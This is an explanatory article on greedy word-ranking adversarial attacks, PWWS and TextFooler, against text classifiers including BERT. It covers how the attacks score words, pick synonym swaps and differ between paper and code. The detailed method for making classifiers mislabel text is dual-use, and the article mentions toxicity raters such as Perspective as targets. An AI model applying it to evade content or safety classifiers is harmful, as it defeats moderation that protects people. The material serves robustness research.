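# Greedy word-importance ranking attacks on text classifiers: PWWS and TextFooler

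## Text classifiers, synonym swaps and the idea of ranking words

Greedy word-importance ranking attacks are methods for making a text classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) give a wrong answer by changing a few words of its input. The attacker first ranks the words by how much each one influences the classifier's output, then starts with the most influential and swaps each for a supposed synonym until the category changes. "Greedy" means that the method takes the swap that looks best at each step and never revisits it.

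The two best-known examples date from 2019. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, named after the last four words of the title. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and used it to attack BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, a software library for running such attacks. A BERT-based classifier rated the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% probability. When TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the same classifier rated the phrase as negative with 100% probability. Swaps like this cut BERT's accuracy from around 90% to under 15% on nearly every dataset TextFooler's inventors tried. Few of the swaps preserve meaning as well as this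 one, and much of the later research is about how much of the drop is due to brittle classifiers and how much to a loose definition of "synonym".

### What a text classifier returns

A classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The probabilities add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. A function called softmax usually computes them from the labels' raw scores. It raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives a positive number, and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

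In sentiment classification the labels are typically "positive" and "negative", as in the actor example. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Given this premise, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be (contradiction).

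The 2019 experiments used three main kinds of classifier. Two of them, the word-based convolutional network and the word-based recurrent network, use a fixed dictionary and turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, and all words missing from the dictionary share one "unknown" entry. A convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence of embeddings. Jin and colleagues used filters spanning three, four or five words, which respond to short phrases. A recurrent network processes the words in order and updates a running state after each one. The usual variant, the LSTM (long short-term memory), keeps information over longer stretches of text.

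BERT differs mainly in its pretraining. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the network on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, chiefly by hiding some of the text and having the network predict the hidden parts from the words on both sides. To make a classifier, they added one output layer and continued training all the parameters on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. The base version has 110 million parameters. It uses a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, so it normally splits a rare word into familiar fragments instead of marking it as "unknown". On one set of short film reviews, Jin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79.9% for their convolutional network, 82.2% for their LSTM and 85.8% for BERT. In 2019 it was not yet known whether BERT was also more resistant to attack.

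### Adversarial examples without invisible changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs on it. The idea took hold in image recognition, where it has a neat definition. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, set it out: for an image $x$ and a classifier $F$, find an altered image $x'$ such that

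$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x' - x\|_p < \varepsilon .$$

The second condition keeps the total change to the pixels below a small limit $\varepsilon$. Each pixel is a number from 0 to 255, so a slightly different number is still a valid pixel, and viewers don't notice the change. An attacker with access to the model can also compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel for the greatest effect.

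Neither convenience carries over to text. Words are discrete, so when an attacker nudges an embedding, the result generally matches no word, and the nearest real word may be irrelevant, as Gao and colleagues warned. Any two different texts can also be told apart, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in a one-line review flipped a fine-tuned BERT's prediction from negative to positive, and any reader comparing the two versions can find the edit.

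So a definition for text needs a criterion other than invisibility. Morris and colleagues proposed that a successful example is one that achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies a stated set of linguistic constraints. Jin and colleagues had already formalized a version of this for TextFooler, requiring that the classifier's label change and that a similarity function score the new text at or above a threshold $\varepsilon$ against the original. Outside the formal definition, they also required that people would still give the text its original label, take it to mean the same thing and find that it looks natural and grammatical. Ren and colleagues likewise ruled out misspellings, bad grammar and significant shifts in meaning.

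An altered text is a valid adversarial example if it changes the label and meets such requirements. The requirements concern human judgement, but the algorithm can enforce only a computed proxy for it, such as a similarity score. If the proxy is too lax, a text can count as a successful attack even though its meaning has changed.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and do. PWWS and TextFooler both assume a "black box" setting, in which the attacker has no access to the classifier's parameters, gradients or internal structure. The attacker can only submit texts, and each submission, called a query, returns the predicted label and the probabilities. Neither algorithm limits the number of queries.

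The usual argument for this setting is that companies run their classifiers on their own servers and outsiders reach them only through an interface. Gao and colleagues gave the example of Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is. It is realistic to assume that the parameters are hidden, but less realistic to assume that queries are free, since commercial services restrict free use, as Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) noted in *TextBugger*. The probabilities matter even more. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so an attacker who saw only labels would find most words equally unimportant. With probabilities, the attacker can compare words by smaller effects, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.90.

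### Four parts and three measures

The *TextAttack* library breaks every attack into four parts, and the division makes it much easier to see what two attacks have in common.

The goal defines when the attack has succeeded. PWWS and TextFooler are "untargeted", meaning that any wrong label counts as success. The candidate sets contain the possible replacements for each word, and the constraints are rules that a swap must satisfy, for instance that an adjective must replace an adjective. Together the candidate sets and constraints define the search space, which is all the altered texts the attack could produce. The search method determines which of those texts the attack tries.

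An attack needs an efficient search method because there are far too many possible versions of a text to try them all. A 20-word review with ten permitted substitutes for each word has $11^{20}$ versions, or roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$, counting the option of leaving a word unchanged. A greedy attack that scores each word once and then tries each word's substitutes in turn needs about 220 queries at most. It can miss a combination that a fuller search would find, but word-importance ranking relies on the assumption that a fuller search is seldom necessary.

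Three measures recur in the results. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label the attack changed, and researchers normally attack only texts that the model originally classified correctly. The perturbed-word rate is the share of a text's words that the attack replaced.

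Attack success rate is not simply 100% minus the after-attack accuracy. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 short film reviews, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, or from 860 correct answers to 115. The attack therefore changed 745 of the 860 correct answers, a success rate of 86.6%. Subtracting the after-attack accuracy from 100% would give 88.5%, because it would also count the 140 reviews that BERT had already got wrong. The difference is larger for less accurate models. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the success rate is 50%, but the subtraction gives 70%.

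The perturbed-word rate has to be interpreted with the length of the text in mind, because a rate of 10% means two changed words in a 20-word review and more than twenty in a 215-word one. None of the three measures shows whether the altered text kept its meaning.

### The datasets

Six datasets come up repeatedly. MR and IMDB contain film reviews. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun assembled the Yelp and AG News sets in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). Bowman and colleagues created SNLI, an entailment corpus, and Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced its successor, MultiNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). The lengths below are the averages Jin and colleagues reported.

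| Dataset | Labels | Contents | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | positive, negative | 10,662 snippets of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 20 |
| IMDB | positive, negative | 50,000 full-length film reviews | 215 |
| Yelp | positive, negative | 598,000 customer reviews | 152 |
| AG News | world, sports, business, science and technology | 127,600 news headlines with descriptions | 43 |
| SNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 570,152 sentence pairs built on photo captions | 8 |
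| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of speech and writing | 11 |

The figure for SNLI evidently covers only the hypothesis, since Bowman and colleagues give average lengths of 14.1 words for premises and 8.3 for hypotheses. An attack on an eight-word sentence has few words to change, and one swap alters an eighth of the sentence. Reported lengths also vary between papers. Ren and colleagues list an average of 278.6 words for AG News, which looks more like a character count. MultiNLI results usually come in pairs because, as *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains, the corpus has a "matched" test set, drawn from the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" one, drawn from genres absent in training.

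### From explaining predictions to changing them

Ranking words by their influence began as a way to explain classifiers. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, deleted words from film-review sentences and recorded the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. For their most accurate model, a bidirectional LSTM, the top word was "masterpiece", with an importance of 104. It scored 32 in a one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in a plain recurrent network, the least accurate of the three. The better models relied more on a few informative words, so an attacker may need to change only those words.

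In a second experiment, they looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would flip the prediction. Checking every combination is infeasible, so they trained a separate model by reinforcement learning to choose the deletions. They noted that this resembles work on adversarial examples but differs in its aim, which was to explain how a model decides. They did not try to keep the shortened text realistic.

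In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta (2017) ranked words by their contribution to the predicted label and edited them in that order until the label changed, removing some adverbs, inserting others and replacing the remaining words. They defined a word's contribution as the effect of deleting it, and their formula has a separate case for deletions that change the label, much as TextFooler's does. They found this too slow to compute for long reviews and approximated it with gradients, so their attack needed access to the model.

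Their results already show a problem that recurs throughout this line of work, which is that an attack can succeed by changing a text's meaning. On IMDB the attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%. Its replacements included synonyms, typos that happen to be real words, and keywords typical of the opposite sentiment within a film genre. Without the genre keywords, accuracy fell only to 57.31%, so more than half of the drop depended on words that are not synonyms. In one published example, "a real winner" becomes "a real whiner". The average similarity score between original and altered reviews was still 0.92.

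DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, made the procedure a black-box one in January 2018. It scores every word using queries alone, then misspells the highest-scoring ones, turning "Team" into "Taem" or "Texm". One of its four scores is the change in the output when the "unknown" token replaces the word. For a word-based model, a misspelling is usually an unknown word, so this score measures almost exactly what the edit will do. If the edit is a synonym swap instead, the score still measures how much the old word mattered, but not how the new word will affect the output.

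TextBugger followed in December 2018. Its black-box version ranks a document's sentences, then ranks the words within them by the effect of deleting them. For each word, it picks whichever of five edits lowers the correct label's probability most. Four of the edits alter characters, for example by inserting a space into the word. The fifth substitutes a near neighbour in an embedding space. Li and colleagues found this could be a problem because some embeddings place "worst" near "better", as the two words occur in similar contexts. When they edited 10% of the words at random, the attack succeeded at most 2.7% of the time, while the version of TextBugger that picks words by gradient succeeded 80% to 95% of the time and mostly changed fewer words.

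Ren and colleagues ruled out misspellings because a spell checker can undo many of them before the classifier runs. PWWS and TextFooler kept the word ranking but swapped in real words. For *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues broke sixteen published attacks into four components each. Eight of the attacks, including the four below, use the same greedy ranked search. These four differ mostly in which replacements they allow and how they check them. For PWWS, the library lists no similarity check beyond the choice of dictionary.

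| Attack | What may replace a word | Main constraint on the result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (2018) | misspellings | limit on the number of character edits |
| TextBugger (2018) | misspellings, near neighbours in an embedding space | minimum sentence similarity |
| PWWS (2019) | synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database; names of the same type | none listed |
| TextFooler (2019) | near neighbours in an embedding space adjusted for synonyms | minimum word and sentence similarity, same part of speech |

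## How the attacks score each word

PWWS and TextFooler measure a word's influence differently, and the difference can change which word comes first.

Let $x = w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$ be a text, $y$ its true label, and $P(y \mid x)$ the probability the classifier gives that label. The attacks start from texts that the classifier labels correctly, so $y$ is also the predicted label.

### Deleting the word

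TextFooler removes one word, submits what is left and records how far the true label's probability falls. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the deletion score is

$$D_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus i}).$$

Researchers who study how classifiers reach their decisions call this score "leave-one-out" or "occlusion". *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces it to work from 2008. The score can be negative. For example, removing the word "slow" from a positive review usually makes the positive label more probable.

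Jin and colleagues added a second case for deletions that change the predicted label. If the prediction moves from $y$ to a rival label $y'$, the rival's gain counts too:

$$D_i = \big[P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus i})\big] + \big[P(y' \mid x_{\setminus i}) - P(y' \mid x)\big].$$

With only two labels, this extra term doesn't change the ranking. The two probabilities add up to one, so the other label gains exactly what the true label loses, and the score doubles for any word whose deletion flips the prediction. Those words already ranked highest, because flipping the prediction means pushing the true label's probability below 0.5, which is a larger fall than any deletion that leaves the prediction unchanged can cause.

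With three or more labels, the term can change how words rank. Suppose a classifier rates a sentence pair 0.50 entailment, 0.40 neutral and 0.10 contradiction. Deleting "outside" gives 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, while deleting "man" gives 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. Deleting "man" lowers entailment by 0.12 and leaves the prediction unchanged, so "man" scores 0.12. Deleting "outside" lowers entailment by only 0.10, but it changes the prediction to neutral, so neutral's gain of 0.15 is added and "outside" scores 0.25. This suits an untargeted attack, because it favours words whose deletion moves the prediction towards a particular wrong label.

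TextFooler deletes words only to test their importance, so even if a deletion flips the prediction, the attack still has to find a permitted replacement with a similar effect. After ranking the words, it discards stop words, mostly function words like "the" and "when", to avoid breaking the grammar. Jin and colleagues' examples of stop words include "none", which can carry most of the meaning in an entailment pair.

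### Blanking the word out

The other way to take a word away is to put a token in its place that the model treats as unknown. If $\hat{x}_i$ is the text with its $i$-th word replaced in this way, the unknown-token score, or saliency, is

$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i).$$

Ren and colleagues took the idea from the research on explaining classifiers, including the erasure experiments by Li and colleagues.

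Replacing a word with the unknown token leaves every other word in place, whereas deleting it makes its neighbours adjacent. Without "charming", the phrase "A charming and funny film" begins "A and funny", so a convolutional filter that spans three words responds to a combination that the original never contained. With the unknown token, the filter responds to a placeholder instead. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared the two scores inside otherwise identical attacks and found that they work about equally well.

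### Testing the synonyms first

PWWS uses saliency as one of two ingredients. The other comes from trying out the replacements before deciding on the order. For each word, PWWS submits the text once with every synonym in the word's candidate set and keeps the synonym that lowers the true label's probability most. If $x_i^*$ is the text with that synonym in place, the largest fall is

$$\Delta P_i^* = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_i^*).$$

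PWWS then turns the saliencies of all the words into weights with a softmax and multiplies:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^* .$$

The result, $H_i$, is the probability-weighted saliency, and PWWS replaces words in descending order of $H_i$. The weight is always positive, so $H_i$ has the same sign as the synonym term. PWWS skips words that have no synonyms, however salient they are.

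### One sentence, three scores

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A charming and funny film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity the softmax covers only the three content words.

| Word | Deletion score | Saliency | Largest fall from a synonym | Softmax weight | PWWS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 | 0.387 | 0.015 |
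| funny | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.326 | 0.131 |
| film | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.287 | 0.029 |

For "charming", the softmax weight is $e^{0.35} / (e^{0.35} + e^{0.18} + e^{0.05}) = 1.419 / 3.668 = 0.387$, and multiplying it by 0.04 gives 0.015. Including "A" and "and" in the softmax would increase the denominator equally for all words, so the order of these three would not change.

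Deletion and saliency both rank "charming" first, "funny" second and "film" last. PWWS ranks "funny" first and "charming" last, behind even "film". "Charming" matters most to the prediction, but the classifier's output is nearly the same with any of the available synonyms, so replacing the word barely helps the attacker. "Funny" matters less to the prediction, but one of its synonyms lowers the probability of the correct class more.

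A better order does not always mean fewer changed words. If the effects of the swaps added up, an attack in deletion order would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.86 and then to 0.46, while PWWS would lower it to 0.50 and then to 0.40. Both attacks need two swaps because 0.50 is only a tie. If the best synonym for "funny" had lowered the probability to 0.49, PWWS would have needed only one swap, and the attack in deletion order still two.

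### How little the saliency weight can do

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) scores each word mainly by the probability change and uses saliency to adjust it, which is nearly the reverse of what its name suggests.

All the saliencies in a text start from the same $P(y \mid x)$, which cancels when one subtracts one saliency from another:

$$S_i - S_j = P(y \mid \hat{x}_j) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i) \le 1,$$

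because both terms on the right are probabilities. The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on this difference, so

$$\frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_j}} = e^{S_i - S_j} \le e \approx 2.72 .$$

No word's weight can be more than 2.72 times another's. Two weights differ this much only if blanking out one word takes the true label's probability to 0 and blanking out the other leaves it at 1. The ratio is usually much smaller. In the example above, "charming" has seven times the saliency of "film" but only 1.35 times the weight. In a 200-word review where one word has a saliency of 0.5 and the rest have zero, that word's weight is about 0.0082 and each other word's weight is about 0.0050.

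The synonym term has no such limit. In the example it differs by a factor of ten between "funny" and "charming", and it can be arbitrarily close to zero for a word whose synonyms the classifier treats like the word itself. If one word's best synonym causes a fall more than 2.72 times as large as another's, the first word ranks higher whatever the saliencies are. Saliency can change the order only when the synonym terms are closer than that. For instance, a saliency lead of 0.1 can make up for a synonym term that is about 10% smaller.

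The softmax is what puts "film" above "charming". Multiplying by the raw saliencies instead would give 0.014 for "charming", 0.072 for "funny" and 0.005 for "film", which would reverse that order. So PWWS in effect ranks words mainly by how much each word's best synonym lowers the probability of the true class, with a small boost for salient words.

### Words that cover for each other

All three scores change one word at a time, so they work badly when the text contains redundant cues. Suppose the classifier needs only one of "charming" and "funny" to call the review positive. Deleting either word leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.89, while deleting both lowers it to 0.30. Each word then has a deletion score of 0.01, lower than the 0.02 for "film", even though the two together determine the prediction. PWWS has the same problem because it also tests each synonym with the other cue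 still in place.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found both kinds of text when they studied "typed decision models", classifiers that take their list of possible labels from the user with each request. One model recognised a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York with a probability of 0.997, and the single word "horária" ("time", as an adjective) accounted for 0.995 of it. The same model recognised a request for notifications about calendar events with a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the decision. The probability did not show whether a decision depended on a single word.

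They also measured how good the deletion ranking is. For short requests, they split the text into at most eight words or spans and ran the model on every possible subset, up to 256 in total. This gave them each unit's exact Shapley value, which is its average effect when units are added to an empty text in every possible order. They then removed units in each method's order and recorded how fast support for the decision fell. The Shapley order beat the deletion order in all six comparisons, by 5 to 23 percentile points among all possible orders, and deletion was one of the two worst methods tested. Still, in a separate test on four combinations of model and language, removing words in deletion order always lowered support for the decision faster than removing them at random.

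Attackers can't practically use exact Shapley values instead, because the number of word subsets to evaluate doubles with each added word. A 20-word review has about a million subsets, and a typical IMDB review has far too many to evaluate. Leave-one-out scores are a crude approximation that takes one query per word.

Redundancy also makes the ranking go out of date. Once an attack has neutralised "charming", the prediction depends on "funny", but PWWS and TextFooler rank the words only once, on the original text, and keep to that order. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how quickly such scores can shift. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question given to a reading-comprehension model. Removing one such word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. PWWS and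 TextFooler do continue down the list until the label changes or the words run out, so a badly placed word will often lead to extra changes rather than a failed attack.

### A text with a hole in it

Deleting a word can also change the probability for a reason unrelated to the word's meaning. The deletion can leave a phrase like "A and funny film", which a reviewer would not write. Classifiers learn from text written by people, so this input is "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data, and there is little reason to trust a model's output on it.

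*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical sentiment model that labels all ungrammatical text negative, so scores based on deleting words would reflect grammar rather than sentiment. The model correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting nearly any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and changes the label to negative, so nearly every word appears vital. In a negative review, the label would stay negative after every deletion, and no word would appear to matter.

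The damage from leaving a gap in the sentence is harmless to an attack if it is the same for every word. If every gap lowered the true label's probability by 0.05, all the deletion scores would rise by 0.05 and the order would stay the same. The softmax weights in PWWS would also stay the same, because adding a constant to every saliency multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. But the damage varies by word. Deleting "and" from the example leaves "A charming funny film", which is good English, while deleting "film" leaves a fragment.

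Feng and colleagues documented an error in the opposite direction, in which models stay confident when almost no words are left. They repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. This shortened entailment hypotheses from SNLI to an average of 1.5 words. In one case the model still predicted "contradiction" with a probability of 0.71 when the hypothesis was just the word "dancing". Human accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 76% to 28% when people were given the shortened hypotheses. A word can therefore get a low deletion score because the model is overconfident on broken text, even if the word carries information. The models tested predate BERT. Training the SNLI model to be less confident on the shortened hypotheses raised their average length only to 2.2 words.

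Harbecke and Alt's method uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, and scores the original word by the average change in the prediction across these replacements. They compared this score with the deletion and unknown-token scores on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and averaged the correlations over the sentences in each of three datasets. The correlation with the deletion score was 0.60 on MultiNLI, 0.52 on short film reviews and 0.25 on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. With the unknown-token score, it was 0.58, 0.47 and 0.21. The scores clearly measure different things, especially on the grammar task.

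This does not make the filled-in version the right one for a synonym attack, because averaging over words that merely fit the slot mixes the effect of losing the old word with the effect of gaining a new and possibly opposite one. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only the filled-in version gave "forced" a high score, because BERT's proposals included "warm", "beautiful" and "nice", which turned the prediction positive. A synonym attack should not be allowed to replace "forced" with "warm".

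Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to removal scores for a different reason, which concerns where the model's answer on a broken text comes from. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every word leads to the same input, a lone mask, and the fine-tuning data never contained one. The prediction for it comes from leftovers such as the random starting weights, and every importance score depends on that arbitrary number. (The ranking of words within a longer text is less exposed than this, since each word leaves different surroundings behind.)

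They then tested which way of removing words lowers accuracy least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on SNLI and on short film reviews, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and used the remaining accuracy as a sign of how much the text now differed from the training data. Replacing tokens with the mask token and hiding them from the network's attention mechanism preserved the most accuracy. Deleting them, as TextFooler does, was up to 4.7 points worse. Filling the gaps with words from a language model, much as Harbecke and Alt recommend, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although some of that loss may have occurred because the new words changed the text's meaning.

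Adding texts with missing tokens to the training data raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods, though it lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average. It also reduced the drop in confidence from removing the most "important" tokens, by as much as 24 points on one dataset of yes/no questions. This suggests that much of a word's apparent importance in ordinary models comes from the model's reaction to the gap left by removing it.

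Hase and colleagues removed at least a fifth of the tokens in the robustness test, whereas scoring a word removes only that word. This difference matters because Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that missing parts of an input can tilt models, including the language model Llama-3.1-8B, towards particular labels, and that the severity of this tilt depends strongly on the share removed. Removing one word probably disturbs a 200-word review only slightly and a short SNLI hypothesis more seriously.

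Papers disagree on whether a placeholder is a neutral way to remove a word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats a mask token as a baseline that removes a word's meaning without making the input abnormal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) limits that claim to models trained to treat the mask as missing information, which excludes models trained only to predict the next word. The narrower claim is more convincing, and BERT only partly meets its condition, because its pretraining used mask tokens heavily but ordinary fine-tuning does not. PWWS uses the unknown token instead, which BERT rarely encounters.

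Newer work has moved towards keeping sentences complete when scoring words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) modifies LIME, an explanation method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. It replaces the deletions with fluent substitutes written by a large language model. On BERT classifiers, the new scores matched the words that human annotators had marked as decisive much better than LIME's did. On film reviews, the match was 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This was 34% higher than for the original LIME, which therefore scored roughly at chance.

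An attack's word scores should be judged by how well they show which words the model relies on, not by whether people agree with them. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a model was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl and treated "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. This is absurd as an account of what the question means, but Feng and colleagues point out that the fault lies in the model, not the score, and an attacker wants to find such faults.

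An attacker needs a score that predicts which words have a synonym that will lower the probability. Deletion and saliency predict this indirectly, from texts that the attack will never submit as its final answer. The synonym term in PWWS measures it on a text with a real word in every position. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even a single substitution can take an input out of distribution, but the finished adversarial text will contain the same substitution, so any effect this has belongs in the score. Distortions from missing words enter PWWS only through the saliency weights, where they can shift the balance between two words by at most a factor of 2.72.

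## How the attacks replace words, and what this costs

After ranking the words, both attacks replace them in order. TextFooler chooses a substitute when it reaches each word, by testing candidates in the text with earlier replacements included. PWWS chooses its substitutes during the ranking, so it only has to insert them.

### TextFooler's replacement step

TextFooler first drops the stop words from its ranked list. TextAttack's version of the attack takes its stop words from the original code. They include "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing one of these words. They also include "empty" and "hundred", which are harder to explain. In entailment pairs, this version changes only the hypothesis.

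For each remaining word, Jin and colleagues prescribe the following steps:

1. Find the 50 words whose embeddings are closest to the word's own, and discard any with a cosine similarity below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)
2. Discard candidates that an automatic tagger assigns to a different part of speech.
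3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compute the similarity between the sentences before and after the swap. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, supplies the score. Discard candidates that score below a threshold.
4. Submit each of the remaining texts to the classifier.
5. If any of them gets a wrong label, pick the one most similar to the original text and stop.
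6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that gives the true label its lowest probability, as long as this is lower than before the swap. If no candidate lowers it, leave the word alone. Either way, go on to the next word.

If the list runs out before the label changes, the attack has failed.

TextFooler uses similarity to choose between candidates only in step 5. In step 6, it picks the most damaging candidate that passes the similarity threshold. When TextFooler attacked BERT on short film reviews, it changed about three words per review on average, so it typically chose about two of the replacements for damage and only the last for closeness of meaning.

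The sentence check in step 3 removes some bad candidates. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the check and to "melrose mise" without it.

### Embeddings that separate synonyms from antonyms

Ordinary embeddings would be a poor source of synonyms because they often place opposites close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one widely used set as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", two of which are antonyms.

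Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes a finished set of embeddings and moves them to reduce the sum of three penalties. Let $d(u,w)$ be one minus the cosine similarity of two words, and let a prime mark the distance after the move. The penalties are

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d'(u,w)), \qquad \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d'(u,w), \qquad \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d'(u,w) - d(u,w)).$$

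The antonym penalty pushes the vectors of opposites apart until they are at right angles. The synonym penalty pulls the vectors of synonyms together, ideally until they point in the same direction. The neighbour penalty discourages words that started close together from drifting apart, which preserves most of what the embeddings had captured from the original text. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three penalties equal weight. They took 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two dictionaries, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the procedure ran in under two minutes on a laptop.

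After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Counter-fitting also raised the correlation between the embeddings TextFooler uses and human judgements of word similarity from 0.69 to 0.74 on the SimLex-999 test. Individual annotators' agreement with the averaged human ranking was 0.78.

That is a good score for the time, but it measures how well the embeddings rank word pairs by similarity, and an attack needs words that can replace each other. The new neighbours of "expensive" included "afford", and those of "British" included "London" and "BBC". These lists come from a different set of embeddings than TextFooler's, so its exact neighbours may differ. The part-of-speech filter should catch "afford", but other errors get through because each word has only one embedding for all its senses. "Testify" is close to "show" in the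 sense of giving evidence, but not in the sense of letting someone see an object. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

### The paper and the code

TextAttack's developers found that TextFooler's released code was looser than the paper in several ways, including a minimum word similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.7. TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would explain another error that Jin and colleagues list, in which "motorcycle" replaced "biking" to give "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

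The sentence check was meant to convert the angle between two sentence embeddings into a similarity by dividing it by π and subtracting the result from one, but the code left out the division. This made the attack stricter: with a threshold of 0.5, the correct formula would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees, whereas the code allowed only 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack's version, however, compares only a window of 15 words and skips the check for texts shorter than that, which exempts many of the short film reviews.

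Jin and colleagues describe the check as comparing the new text with the source text, but their pseudocode and TextAttack's version compare it with the current, already altered text. Small changes can therefore add up over a long attack. Three swaps in the same window, each within the limit of 29 degrees, could in the worst case move the sentence embedding by 86 degrees. The attack uses the source text again only at step 5, when every earlier swap is already fixed.

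### PWWS's replacement step

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. This avoids antonyms, but a candidate can still have the wrong sense, because Ren and colleagues put the synonyms for all of a word's senses into one candidate set. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, gives an example in which PWWS changed "marvellous" to "tall" in a film review's praise of the music, presumably through the sense in "tall story".

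If the word is a named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, PWWS adds one more candidate, which is the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the true label. For a person's name in a sports report, this is the most common personal name in the dataset that no sports report contains. The new name would be hard to defend as a synonym, because the text is now about someone else and the name was chosen because it points to a different label, though Ren and colleagues consider the change in meaning slight. In the same film review, PWWS replaced "Nusrat", "Fateh" and "Phoolan" with "BAD", apparently because the software that detects names had mistaken the capitalised word for a name.

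Choosing names this way also requires a labelled dataset, which goes beyond the black-box setting, so TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves this step out. As a result, results from TextAttack and from the original code aren't strictly comparable.

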